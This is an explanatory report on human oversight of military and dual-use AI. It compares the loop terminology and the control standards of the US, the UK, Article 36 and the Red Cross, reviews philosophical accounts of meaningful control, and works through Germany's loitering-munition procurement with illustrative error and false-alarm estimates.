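# Human oversight of military and dual-use AI: what it requires and how well it works

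## Terms, law and the kinds of body that give advice

Human oversight of military AI means the arrangements by which people watch, direct, correct or stop AI systems that armed forces use. Governments, armed forces and their suppliers all promise it, but in different words and on different conditions. The wording determines which systems a rule covers and what a person has to do before anyone is attacked.

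### In, on and out of the loop

A warship carries a gun that defends it against missiles. Once the crew switch it on, the gun tracks incoming objects by radar and fires unless somebody stops it. A loitering munition is a small armed aircraft that can circle for a while before it dives. It searches an area for a kind of target and attacks when its sensors find a match. An analyst at a headquarters reviews a list of targets that software has drawn from intelligence data and passes the ones they approve to a crew who carry out the strikes.

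The usual terms describe a person's position in a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. The analyst is in the loop because no strike follows without an approval. The gun's crew are on the loop because they supervise and can intervene. Whoever launched the munition is out of the loop if they take no part after its search starts. These labels describe a way of using a weapon better than they describe the weapon itself. For example, some loitering munitions have a video link, and an operator who must confirm the dive over that link is in the loop.

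The labels also leave out the quality of the decision, since a person counts as in the loop whether they have seconds or hours to make it. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes a scenario in which an officer receives a target recommendation from a coalition partner's model at 02:47, with a confidence score of 0.94. The officer has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal adviser has thirty. Intelligence staff the officer has never met spent sixteen hours building the picture behind the recommendation.

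Officials use the phrase "human in the loop" loosely. Before the current United States policy took effect, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. It said that, contrary to a common belief, the phrase appeared nowhere in Defense Department policy and no rule required a human in the loop. By 2026 the phrase had entered American targeting doctrine. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, the revised doctrine describes present systems as "human in the loop" and future ones in which AI initiates actions while people monitor, a role usually called "on the loop". A Pentagon official nevertheless told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions".

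### Autonomous weapons, decision support and dual-use AI

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition closely resembles the one in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. The gun and the munition both meet it. The department puts weapons like the gun in an "operator-supervised" subclass because a person can halt them before the damage becomes unacceptable, but they are still autonomous weapon systems.

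Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends largely on what "select" means. Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance, if it engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has chosen. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. So a munition sent against one column on one road is semi-autonomous, while the same munition sent to look for any tank of that model is autonomous, even though the last few seconds of flight may be identical. In the second case, as the Turkish outlet Anews explains, the operator does not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when and where.

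Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the department had carried this definition over from its 2012 directive. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the United States Congress, reported that international forums still have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Tan (2026) complained in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that disagreement persists in Washington too.

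A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or courses of action and leaves the formal decision to a person. The analyst's list comes from one. Under the American definitions, a weapon system with functions that cue targets to an operator or rank those already selected is semi-autonomous, and the department's directive applies to it. The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapon systems, so a separate program that does the same work at a headquarters can fall outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, published by the think tank CSIS after a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive, argues that the whole software chain, from fusing sensor data to deciding when to strike, should count as a weapon system in its own right. The gap is real, but it is less clear whether a wider definition of autonomous weapons is the right way to close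 it, because the analyst still decides, at least formally, and a rule for weapons that act alone would not cover how the analyst should check a list.

Software that informs an analyst may need little change to fire a weapon. In a 2011 doctrine note, the British Ministry of Defence described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who may then authorise an attack. The ministry thought that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step". Article 36, a campaign group named after a treaty article on the legal review of new weapons, quotes the passage in *Killer Robots* (2013), its critique of British policy.

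Dual-use AI serves both civilian and military or security purposes. "Dual-use" is an old export-control term for goods such as machine tools and chemicals. It also fits general-purpose language models well, since the same model can summarise a company's contracts or an intelligence file. Anthropic, for example, supplies its commercial AI tools to the Pentagon's classified networks. Such a model may become part of a decision-support system, though it is not itself a weapon. Its developers will then have trained it without any particular attack in mind, and its users will have had no part in that training.

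### Three duties and the people who owe them

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to all of these systems. Three of its duties are the reason human judgment is at issue.

Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacks that they expect to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precautions require them to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that spare civilians, and to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This last obligation is hard to meet with a loitering munition, because an operator who has no further part in the attack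 after launch cannot call it off.

The duties bind the parties to a conflict and, through them, the people who plan, order and carry out attacks. The law places no duties on machines, and courts cannot try them. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that sets out these duties most fully, addresses its main rules on precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". It also holds commanders responsible if they knew of breaches by their subordinates and did nothing to prevent or punish them. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but accepts the core of these duties as customary law.

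Proportionality is the hardest of the three to hand over to a machine. Nobody can state in general how much civilian harm is too much for a given military advantage. Article 36 argued that the balance requires a moral judgment, and that lawyers and states disagree even about what to weigh on each side. On this view, the law works because people who could break it choose to comply, and having software compute the answer would change the nature of the law, even if the answers were good. The British doctrine note took the opposite view, that an attack without human authorisation would be entirely legal if someone could show that the controlling system assessed the legal principles properly. The ministry admitted that distinction and proportionality would be particularly difficult for a machine, but expected the necessary AI in less than fifteen years, or by 2026.

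Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, has made the more careful version of the British argument. She points out that the law of armed conflict does not explicitly require human control, only that any weapon comply with existing duties, and that a weapon that passes its legal review has met that requirement. She is right about the text of the law, and Article 36 conceded the same point when it asked for a new treaty. It remains unclear whether a person can fulfil these duties for an attack without knowing its target, time and place. That is plausible for the ship's gun, used at sea against objects that fly like missiles, but much less so for a munition that searches for targets over a town.

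### Three wordings

Governments and campaigners have tried to fix the human part in a phrase, and three phrases dominate.

| Wording | Who uses it | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Campaign groups and a number of states | Article 36's paper on British policy, April 2013 |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | United States Department of Defense | Directive 3000.09, November 2012, kept in the 2023 version |
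| Context-appropriate human involvement | British Ministry of Defence | A policy paper issued with the Defence AI Strategy, June 2022 |

Article 36 defined its phrase more fully than later users often do. It asked for control over individual attacks and set three requirements: the operator and planners have adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the weapon's effects; a person takes a positive action to start the attack; and those who assess the information and carry out the attack are accountable for the outcome. The group accepted that one attack may cover several objects, but held that control stops being meaningful once a weapon moves on to further attacks that each need fresh thought. In November 2013, it raised the issue with diplomats in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), just before a meeting under that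 treaty. States have debated autonomous weapons under the treaty ever since.

Use of the term "meaningful human control" spread faster than agreement on what it meant. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warned that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they wanted control over attacks, weapon systems or the critical functions of a weapon. By September 2025, according to The Cove, 42 states had backed meaningful human control in a joint statement to the UN expert group.

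Trabucco doubts that the three requirements form a distinct standard. She argues that commanders must already gather information before an attack, that accountability comes afterwards and has no effect on how the weapon behaves, and that requiring a positive action for every attack loses the speed that autonomy offers. Her point about accountability is strong. Her objection about speed is weaker, because many supporters of the requirement want to slow attacks to the pace of human decisions.

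The phrases also differ in practice over that positive action. The American wording requires designers to build weapons that allow commanders and operators to exercise judgment, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. A crew that switches on the ship's gun as a salvo approaches could meet Article 36's standard, if the salvo counts as one attack. If the crew left the gun running for a month, they would find it hard to meet that standard but might still meet the Pentagon's.

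The British wording falls somewhere in between. Ministers declared that weapons which identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement would be unacceptable. British campaigners welcomed this position in UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, but objected that the government had given little detail about where it would draw the line. The same policy, as quoted by The Cove, refers to meaningful human control achieved "through context-appropriate human involvement", so the vocabularies overlap. Diplomats have fought over the choice of adjective, but Article 36 itself did not insist on one. A paper from the Australian Army Research Centre quotes a briefing in which the group listed "appropriate" and "necessary" human judgment among terms for the same or similar concepts.

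### Who gives advice

Several governments have asked outside bodies which standard to adopt and what it requires in practice. These bodies cannot make rules, and their influence depends a good deal on who appoints them, who sets their questions and whether a minister has to respond to their advice.

Civil ethics councils advise parliaments, governments and the public on moral questions that science and technology raise. Many grew out of debates about medicine and took up military questions late or not at all. The president of the Bundestag appoints the German Ethics Council's 26 members, half proposed by the Bundestag and half by the federal government. Serving members of parliament or government may not sit on the council. The Bundestag or the government can commission an opinion, and the council can also choose its own subjects. The government does not have to reply to the council's opinions.

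Defence ethics committees work for the ministries whose conduct they examine. The French armed forces minister created one in 2020, appoints its members, who include both soldiers and civilians, and refers questions to it, but is free to reject its advice. Britain's defence ministry also chose the members of its AI ethics panel, which is less formal. In the United States, the Defense Innovation Board did a comparable job. The secretary of defense appoints its members, who are largely technologists and executives. The department based the AI ethical principles it adopted in February 2020 on the board's proposals. The people who buy and use the weapons listen to committees of this kind, and the committees depend on those same people for their existence.

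Foreign-policy and international-law councils treat autonomous weapons as a matter of treaties and state conduct. The Netherlands has two, the Advisory Council on International Affairs and the Advisory Committee on Public International Law, which have twice advised jointly on autonomous weapons. The government appoints their members. Ministers usually send the questions, but either house of parliament may also do so, and the councils can take up subjects themselves. Unlike the German and French arrangements, Dutch law requires the responsible minister to give parliament a response to the advice within three months. The minister may reject every recommendation, but members of parliament will see the refusal and can ask for the reasons.

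## What a person needs in order to control a system

An adviser who recommends "meaningful" or "appropriate" control also has to explain what the person in control must know and be able to do. Article 36's three requirements (adequate information, a positive action to start the attack, and accountability) do not explain why a well-informed person might fail to press a working button. Philosophers, psychologists and military researchers have since produced fuller accounts of what control requires.

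An officer might supervise an armed drone as it searches a stretch of road for tanks. When its sensors find a match, the drone sends her an image and attacks after twenty seconds unless she presses a button to abort. Its software reliably tells tanks from cars but sometimes classifies a bulldozer as a tank. She is on the loop, but whether she controls the drone also depends on many other factors.

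### Four conditions for the supervisor

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) base their account of oversight on its purpose, which they take to be reducing risk. They wrote mainly about civilian systems, with the European Union's AI Act in mind, and they treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as the same thing. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold.

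The officer needs causal power, meaning that she can make a relevant difference to the attack. She lacks it if the radio link has dropped, or if the button works but the drone can no longer break off its dive. Sterz and colleagues call a control that only seems to work a "pseudo-option". An unattractive option still counts as real, such as stopping the attack when that would waste an expensive drone.

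She needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about what the drone is doing, what could go wrong and what will happen if she steps in. She lacks this access if the image is too coarse to show a bulldozer's blade. Even with a sharper screen, she would lack it if nobody had told her about the software's weakness or if she did not know that a road crew was working nearby.

Self-control means that an operator can choose any course open to her and follow it through. Her attention may drift after nine hours of correct identifications, which would weaken her self-control, and lack of sleep would have much the same effect. A split-second decision can still be self-controlled. Sterz and colleagues count someone as self-controlled when she slams a stop button by reflex just before a robot injures a worker.

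Finally, she needs fitting intentions, meaning that she has to want to prevent wrongful attacks. A commander who grades her on the number of vehicles destroyed gives her a reason to approve attacks on doubtful targets. An officer who does not care who is in the vehicle does not meet this condition at all, however good her equipment is.

The first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so Sterz and colleagues sum up effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. By this account, an officer whose stop button does not work is not responsible for failing to stop the attack, although whoever put her there may be. People's own sense of responsibility seems to follow similar lines. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a drone-oversight experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves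 and a crash, than participants who had one. These perceptions do not show how well anyone supervised, but an officer who feels that she had little to do with a crash may also watch less carefully for the next one.

A single pressure can weaken several conditions at once. Haste reduces what the officer can learn and, at worst, leaves her no time to press the button. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, grows with the machine's reliability, because it is rational to pay less attention to a machine that is nearly always right. If nothing bad happens for a while, carelessness becomes a habit. Having to account for her decisions may keep the officer alert, but if she must file a report only when she aborts, she has a reason not to abort.

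Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that making people think about a case for some time before deciding helps them resist a system's influence, but also makes them like the system less. Someone with twenty seconds to decide has little time for this anyway. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to job design and recommends stimulating work and real autonomy to help overseers stay attentive. It concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions from overseeing badly.

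Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the words "sufficient" and "fitting" vague, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different levels of knowledge and power. This is reasonable as philosophy, but a defence ministry could accept all four conditions and still declare twenty seconds sufficient.

### How moderate losses combine

A supervisor can meet every condition fairly well and still let many errors through. A simple formula shows why:

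**share of machine errors stopped = chance of noticing × chance of acting once noticed × chance that the action comes in time**

Suppose the drone picks 100 wrong targets over a campaign. The officer notices 80% of them, tries to stop 70% of the attacks she notices, and presses the button in time in 90% of those attempts. She therefore notices 80 errors, tries to stop 56 and stops about 50 (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504). About half of the wrongful attacks go ahead, even though none of the three rates looks alarming on its own. These values are illustrative, but experiments have measured some of the real rates.

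Whether the officer notices an error depends mostly on her knowledge and attention, whether she acts on it depends mostly on her self-control and intentions, and whether she acts in time depends mostly on her causal power. With these values, perfect timing would raise the number of errors she stops from 50 to 56, perfect noticing would raise it to 63, and acting on every error she noticed would raise it to 72. An armed force would therefore gain less from buying better screens than from making it easier for her to abort, for example by no longer requiring the report.

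The multiplication is valid only if each chance refers to the errors that got through the step before, so multiplying a noticing rate from one study by a reaction rate from another may give the wrong result. Errors that are hard to notice also tend to leave less time to react. An officer who needs fifteen seconds to recognise a bulldozer has five left. A second officer with the same training who looks at the same blurred image will often miss the same things as the first. The pair would therefore stop fewer than the 75 or so errors they would stop if he independently caught half of what she missed. The formula also ignores attacks that the officer wrongly aborts, so an officer who aborted every attack would score perfectly even though she had made the weapon useless.

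### Tracking and tracing

The formula takes the machine's errors as given, and a supervisor sees only what the system shows her. Kozlovski (2025) observes in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that people must now supervise systems whose pace and scale far exceed human capabilities, and that writers on the subject have therefore come to regard "mere" control as insufficient. The most influential philosophical account covers everyone who designs and uses the system, not only the operator.

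*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapts a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A powerful drug can stop the mechanism from responding to reasons, while brainwashing can leave it responsive but make the reasons somebody else's. The paper treats a weapon as part of the mechanism through which people act, and derives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

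Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. They borrow the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a true belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. For the drone, this means that the software would class the vehicle as a tank if and only if it were one, across the range of conditions the drone may meet. The system must also follow changes in people's reasons. If the tank's crew surrendered, the officer would have a reason to spare them, and the attack would have to stop.

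A good test record does not establish tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies without a mistake, but researchers found that it relied on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. A drone trained on pictures of tanks in mud could test equally well and then mistake a bulldozer in mud for a tank. Probabilistic software can still meet the tracking condition, but someone has to decide how reliable it must be for its purpose.

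The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in the system's design or use understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. Suppose the drone's programmers know about the bulldozers but regard attacks as the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the software. Nobody is in control, because neither the programmers nor the commander meet both parts of the condition. An alert officer with a working button would not solve this problem unless somebody told her about the bulldozers.

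The two accounts can disagree about the same weapon. Tracking allows a system to follow the reasons of other relevant people, such as designers or legislators, instead of the operator's. A system could therefore be under human control even when its operator has none, which Sterz and colleagues' conditions would reveal.

The word "relevant" is also vague. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that current autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition because they cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires. Yet they also say that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions, since the weapon follows the commander's reasons. They accept that control does not make an attack right. But it is hard to see how the same weapon can fail the tracking condition in the first case and meet it in the second, unless the result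 depends mainly on whose reasons count.

### NATO's wider map

*Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* addresses how an armed force can divide the work of control, which the philosophers do not. The report, by a research group at NATO's Science and Technology Organization, is dated December 2025 and was released in January 2026. It sorts control along three dimensions: when people exercise it (in real time or beforehand), who exercises it (one person or several), and whether it is direct or indirect. The officer who aborts an attack controls the drone directly, alone and in real time. The people who chose the road, trained the classifier and wrote the abort procedure share control, which they exercised earlier and mostly indirectly.

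According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, the group identified 17 methods, ranging from design guidelines and measures of situational awareness to training for whole organisations. It linked them in a "holistic bowtie model" that joins the individual to the system, the organisation and society. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, by Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, presents a model of the same name, whose stated aim is a dynamic balance between people and AI-based systems. Jurriaan van Diggelen, a co-author of that paper, had already argued with van den Bosch and colleagues in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) that control involves people, machines, their interactions and the context, and that it should guide all phases of analysis, design and evaluation.

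The officer's inattention during her nine-hour shift has causes at the wider levels. Her unit sets the length of the shift, and the defence budget determines how many officers the unit has. A ministry that examined only the drone and its screen would miss these causes and could mistake her inattention for a personal failing.

*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper based on four years of the group's work, gives a wider list of reasons to involve people: performance, resilience, safety, legality and ethical commitments. The reason affects what the person needs. *Don't blame me* suggests that an overseer needs both knowledge and causal contribution to prevent ethically undesirable outcomes, but that these may be less critical where oversight serves mainly to improve performance.

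NATO's group found no universal solution, which is plausible because the systems differ so much. But its model, with four levels and 17 methods, is easier to use as a checklist for designers than as a pass-or-fail test for weapons. The group's decision to count choices made beforehand as a form of control matters more, because some writers think such choices can be enough.

### Control fixed before launch

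Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, makes that case in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. Wood argues that the officer can still have meaningful control over her drone even if it has no radio link and she can do nothing more after launching it.

He first objects to the demand for direct control over each individual attack, calling it a "ban in disguise". He says it would outlaw anti-missile systems that armed forces have used for decades and cast doubt on ordinary weapons that scatter several warheads. This objection is unfair to Article 36, which accepted that one attack may cover several objects, but it does count against requiring a person to approve every target as it appears.

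Wood then argues that machines execute processes that people have set and do not decide anything. He adopts Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people write the rules that a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood locates control in the policy loop, so people need to be in that loop. They narrow what the weapon can do through its hardware and through limits on area, time and target. For example, a responsible deployer would keep an anti-tank weapon away from building sites if it could not tell tanks from heavy construction or farming machinery. Wood calls a weapon "will-extending" if its deployers understand it well enough to foresee and constrain its effects.

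Wood rejects tracking as a requirement. His office thermostat holds the temperature he sets, and would keep doing so even if the cold made a visiting colleague ill. Wood says he would then have failed his colleague but would still control the thermostat. Likewise, a person who fires blindly into the air acts criminally and controls the gun, but does not control where the bullets land.

A person can be in the loop without having any control over the system. According to Wood, analysts who approve targets by deferring to decision-support software hand their will over to it. He calls software used in this way "will-offloading".

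Wood acknowledges limits to his defence. He assumes that states act in good faith and that deployers are competent, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. He argues only that lack of control is not the reason to refuse autonomous weapons, not that anyone should use them. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, explores a related idea, in which people authorise a system's future actions through a kind of contract when events will move too fast or too slowly for them to follow. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion from Wood, arguing that states should prohibit weapons with a person out of the loop, but that some weapons with a person on the loop may be acceptable under restrictive conditions.

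The accounts above give a way to test Wood's claim against the supervised drone.

| Condition | Officer with an abort button | Officer who launches without a link |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Lasts until the drone can no longer break off | Ends at launch |
| Epistemic access | Sees the actual vehicle, for a few seconds | Knows the weapon and the area, but not the actual vehicle |
| Self-control | At risk from boredom and haste | Easier to keep, if she has time to plan |
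| Fitting intentions | Must last through the whole watch | Needed when she plans; Wood assumes good faith |
| Tracking | New facts can still stop an attack, through her | Only facts that the sensors and settings cover can stop an attack |
| Tracing | Fails if nobody who accepts responsibility knows the software's weakness | Holds if she knows the weakness and answers for the result |

Advance control does better on self-control and tracing than its critics acknowledge. An officer with an afternoon to plan may think more clearly than one with twenty seconds. Limits also reduce the number of errors before the formula for supervision applies, so there are fewer to catch. If good limits prevented 80 of the 100 wrongful attacks, the other 20 would go ahead if nobody were supervising, compared with about 50 under the officer's supervision alone. With both limits and supervision, about ten would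 go ahead if she still caught half.

The difficulty comes when the facts change after launch. Suppose the officer expected only tanks, but a crew arrives at night to repair the road. She has some chance of seeing them only if she has a link. Without one, the duty to call off a mistaken attack would not protect the crew, because the mistake would not become apparent to anyone. Wood replies that a civilian can also step into the path of a bullet, but a bullet is in the air for a second or so, while a drone may search for hours. Wood accepts that precautions must increase with distance in space and time. His argument is therefore strong for short attacks in places where little can change, but weakens as the search gets longer and civilians are freer to move.

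Wood also expects a great deal of the deployer. In an earlier version of this view, Mark Roorda held that commanders keep control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven replied that a procedure cannot guarantee understanding. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia tribunal, had listed what a general would need to weigh before deploying an autonomous weapon, including whether it could comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could take it over. Wood insists that commanders be competent but does not show that they can meet these demands.

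### Control that people and machines share

Wood assumes that the officer first forms an intention and then uses a machine to carry it out. Ingvild Bode, who studies military AI at the University of Southern Denmark, instead treats control as something that people and machines share and that practice shapes. Her work, which includes *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, is not a direct reply to Wood. It concerns human agency, roughly the capacity to make deliberate choices and act on them. *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues, 2025) examines concerns about human agency across a system's whole lifecycle.

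On this view, even the officer's careful plan is only partly hers. She chose to attack tanks on this road, but a developer decided which sensor readings count as a tank, and intelligence software may have suggested the road. Repeated use also changes what she regards as adequate control. If forty launches go well with the factory settings, her unit may stop reviewing them, and new officers will learn that nobody does. This would happen without anyone deciding to give up control or changing the written rules.

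This is a serious problem for the distinction between extending a person's will and offloading it. Wood concedes that design and training affect whether a decision-support system extends a person's will or offloads it, and the same must be true of the software and settings behind an autonomous weapon. His conditions could be met at the first launch but no longer be met by the fortieth.

Bode's approach has a drawback, because the more people and machines share control, the harder it is to say who answers for an attack. *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain*, published in January 2026 by the AutoPractices project at her university, recommends practices for policymakers, developers and users. Dividing the work among these groups makes sense if each affects the outcome, but it can also separate the programmers who know a weapon's limits from the commander who accepts the blame.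 An armed force that adopts Bode's view therefore still needs at least one person who both knows the weapon's limits and accepts the blame.

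## Limits set before an attack begins

People who know a weapon's weaknesses can do the most about them before launch. Commanders and designers can limit the kinds of target it may attack, the area it searches, how long it operates and how many attacks it makes. They can also restrict its use to certain conditions, such as good visibility or an empty road, and give someone the means to abort an attack.

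These limits guard against different mistakes. A munition restricted to tanks will not attack a bus unless its software mistakes it for a tank. A boundary keeps the munition out of the next village, however its software classifies the vehicles there. A time limit ends the search before the officer's information about the area goes out of date, and a cap on the number of attacks stops one error from repeating. Only the ability to abort can deal with something nobody foresaw, and it requires a working communications link and a person watching.

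Limits can fail too. A boundary in the software works only if the munition can determine its position, and enemies jam satellite navigation. The people who launch the weapon may not have heard of an order to keep it away from towns, or may disobey it under pressure.

### A loitering munition from design to search

In 2026 the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, signed contracts for loitering munitions with Helsing, Stark and Rheinmetall. Different people make the decisions at each stage from design to attack.

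The suppliers' engineers choose the training pictures and decide how closely a vehicle must resemble a tank before the software reports a match. Lowering this threshold makes the munition miss fewer tanks but mistake more civilian vehicles for them. The engineers also program whether the munition crashes harmlessly, turns back or carries on when the radio link fails. Monroy (2026), in *German drones in Lithuania could collide with international law*, writes that Helsing's HX-2 can reportedly recognise and attack targets after losing its connection, and that Rheinmetall's FV-014 has automated routines for the same situation. The defence ministry shares responsibility for this behaviour because it specifies or accepts what it buys.

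Testers then establish whether the munition works. The first framework agreements, with Stark and Helsing, required the products to meet set qualification standards before the Bundeswehr could spend the full sum, according to osna.fm's *German Bundestag Approves €150 Million to Procure Loitering “Kamikaze” Drones*. In late October, defence minister Boris Pistorius said that technical qualification was almost complete (dpa-AFX, *Pistorius*, 2026). A month later, a German brigade in Lithuania began testing around 100 munitions, a mix of the HX-2 and Stark's Virtus. The munitions carried plaster in their warheads and dived onto tanks.

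The Bundeswehr acknowledges that success rates in combat may be far lower than footage of successful hits suggests, according to Világgazdaság's *Oroszország szomszédságában teszteli új fegyvereit Németország* (2026). Such footage is even less informative about the risk to civilians. To learn how often a munition would dive on a tractor, testers have to fly it over many tractors, in different seasons and from different angles, and count the mistakes.

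Lawyers also have to review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The German government says it checks this comprehensively whenever it develops, buys or introduces weapons, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Bundeswehr*. But Article 36 prescribes no procedure and does not require states to publish their findings, so outsiders rarely learn what conditions the reviewers set. The reviewers assess a weapon for its expected use. They might clear a munition for open country but not for towns, and they cannot clear a particular attack in advance.

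Continual software changes make the review harder. An update may change which objects the munition misidentifies as tanks while leaving its airframe, warhead and name the same. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* suggests new legal reviews, where necessary, for substantially altered systems. Somebody still has to decide which alterations are substantial, and a unit that receives a routine update may not think to ask whether it is one of them.

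The commander decides whether to use the munition and, if so, against which targets, within what boundary and for how long. A legal adviser and intelligence staff help to set these limits. Just Security argues that commanders can exercise more control by setting limits beforehand than by intervening at the last minute. It adds that they rarely know fully how a system will perform, since no testing programme can predict every outcome against an enemy who adapts. Somebody has to tell commanders when and how the weapon fails, though they do not need to be able to write code.

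The operator checks the settings and launches. If the plan is several hours old, this check is a last chance to notice that the situation has changed. While the link holds, the operator can watch the search, adjust it and stop an attack. Antena 3's *Germania testează drone kamikaze și tehnologie de țintire asistată de inteligența artificială* notes that a munition that waits in the air gives its operator more time to follow events than a missile fired at a fixed point. The operator loses this advantage when the link drops, and the software then applies developers' and commanders' earlier choices to a scene that none of them can see.

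In Industriemagazin's *Politologe Sauer*, Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr's university in Munich, divides meaningful human control into "control by design" and "control in use". He considers it too crude to require a person in the loop. If nine anti-ship missiles are approaching a frigate on the high seas, he argues, the ship's defences should fire on their own. But he does require people to understand the situation well enough to predict what the weapon will do and, where necessary, influence it.

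### The Red Cross position

The fullest official list of advance limits comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and interprets the law of armed conflict. In its May 2021 position, the committee describes an autonomous weapon as one that strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general "target profile". It made three recommendations to states.

It asked them to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also asked them to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people. For all other autonomous weapons, it proposed a combination of four kinds of limit:

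- on targets, for example by allowing only objects that are military objectives by nature;
- on duration, area and scale, so that a person can exercise judgment over a specific attack;
- on situations, for example by allowing use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects;
- on the way people and machines work together, so that people can supervise effectively, intervene in time and switch the weapon off.

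A munition built to attack tanks could meet the first of these limits, because a tank is a military objective by nature. A lorry usually becomes one only through its use, which a camera may not reveal. The limit on situations would be harder to meet on farmland where people live and work. A munition that keeps searching after its link fails would not meet the demand for timely intervention unless its operators could restore contact before the attack.

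The ban on targeting people is the most contestable part of the proposal, because attacking a tank also endangers the people inside it. The committee's reasons are partly ethical, but it is also concerned that sensors may fail to recognise soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, whom the law protects. A tank crew can surrender too, so the legal difference between the two kinds of target is one of degree, although the problem would arise much more often if a machine targeted individual soldiers.

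In October 2023, the committee's president and the United Nations secretary-general called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026, but states have not done so. Monroy reported that a conference of the parties to the CCW in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding ban on fully autonomous systems. The committee's recommendations therefore remain advice, but a state can adopt the proposed limits without a treaty, in its weapon reviews or its orders.

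### How many false alarms to expect

A planner can make a rough estimate of how often a search will produce a wrong target:

**expected false alarms = lookalike civilian objects per square kilometre × area searched × false-alarm rate**

Suppose, for illustration, that there is one tractor or truck that could pass for a tank in every two square kilometres of farmland. The munition searches 20 square kilometres, and its software mistakes 2% of such vehicles for tanks. It passes ten lookalikes, so the planner should expect 0.5 × 20 × 0.02 = 0.2 false alarms per search, or about one in every five searches.

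A larger area contains more lookalikes, and more arrive during a longer search. The table assumes one new arrival per five square kilometres each hour, and does not count arrivals during the short searches.

| Search | Lookalikes passed | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 20 square kilometres, short | 10 | 0.2 |
| 60 square kilometres, short | 30 | 0.6 |
| 20 square kilometres, three hours | 10 + 12 = 22 | 0.44 |
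| 60 square kilometres, three hours | 30 + 36 = 66 | 1.32 |

Tripling both the area and the time raises the expected number of false alarms more than sixfold. If errors are independent, the longest and widest search has about a 74% chance of at least one false alarm. The munition would then hit a civilian vehicle unless it found a real tank first or somebody aborted the attack. Because it can dive only once, the damage from a single launch is limited. But if a unit sends ten munitions with the same software over the same area, several may pick the same tractor.

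The calculation depends on the false-alarm rate, the input planners are least likely to know. Suppose testers show the software 50 lookalikes and it makes no mistakes. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, or about 0.6 false alarms in the short search of the smaller area. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 2%, the testers would need about 150 lookalikes with no mistakes. Even then, the result would apply only to vehicles and conditions like those in the test. If snow or camouflage netting raised the rate to 20%, the expected number of false alarms would be 2, and measuring the area more precisely would not correct the estimate.

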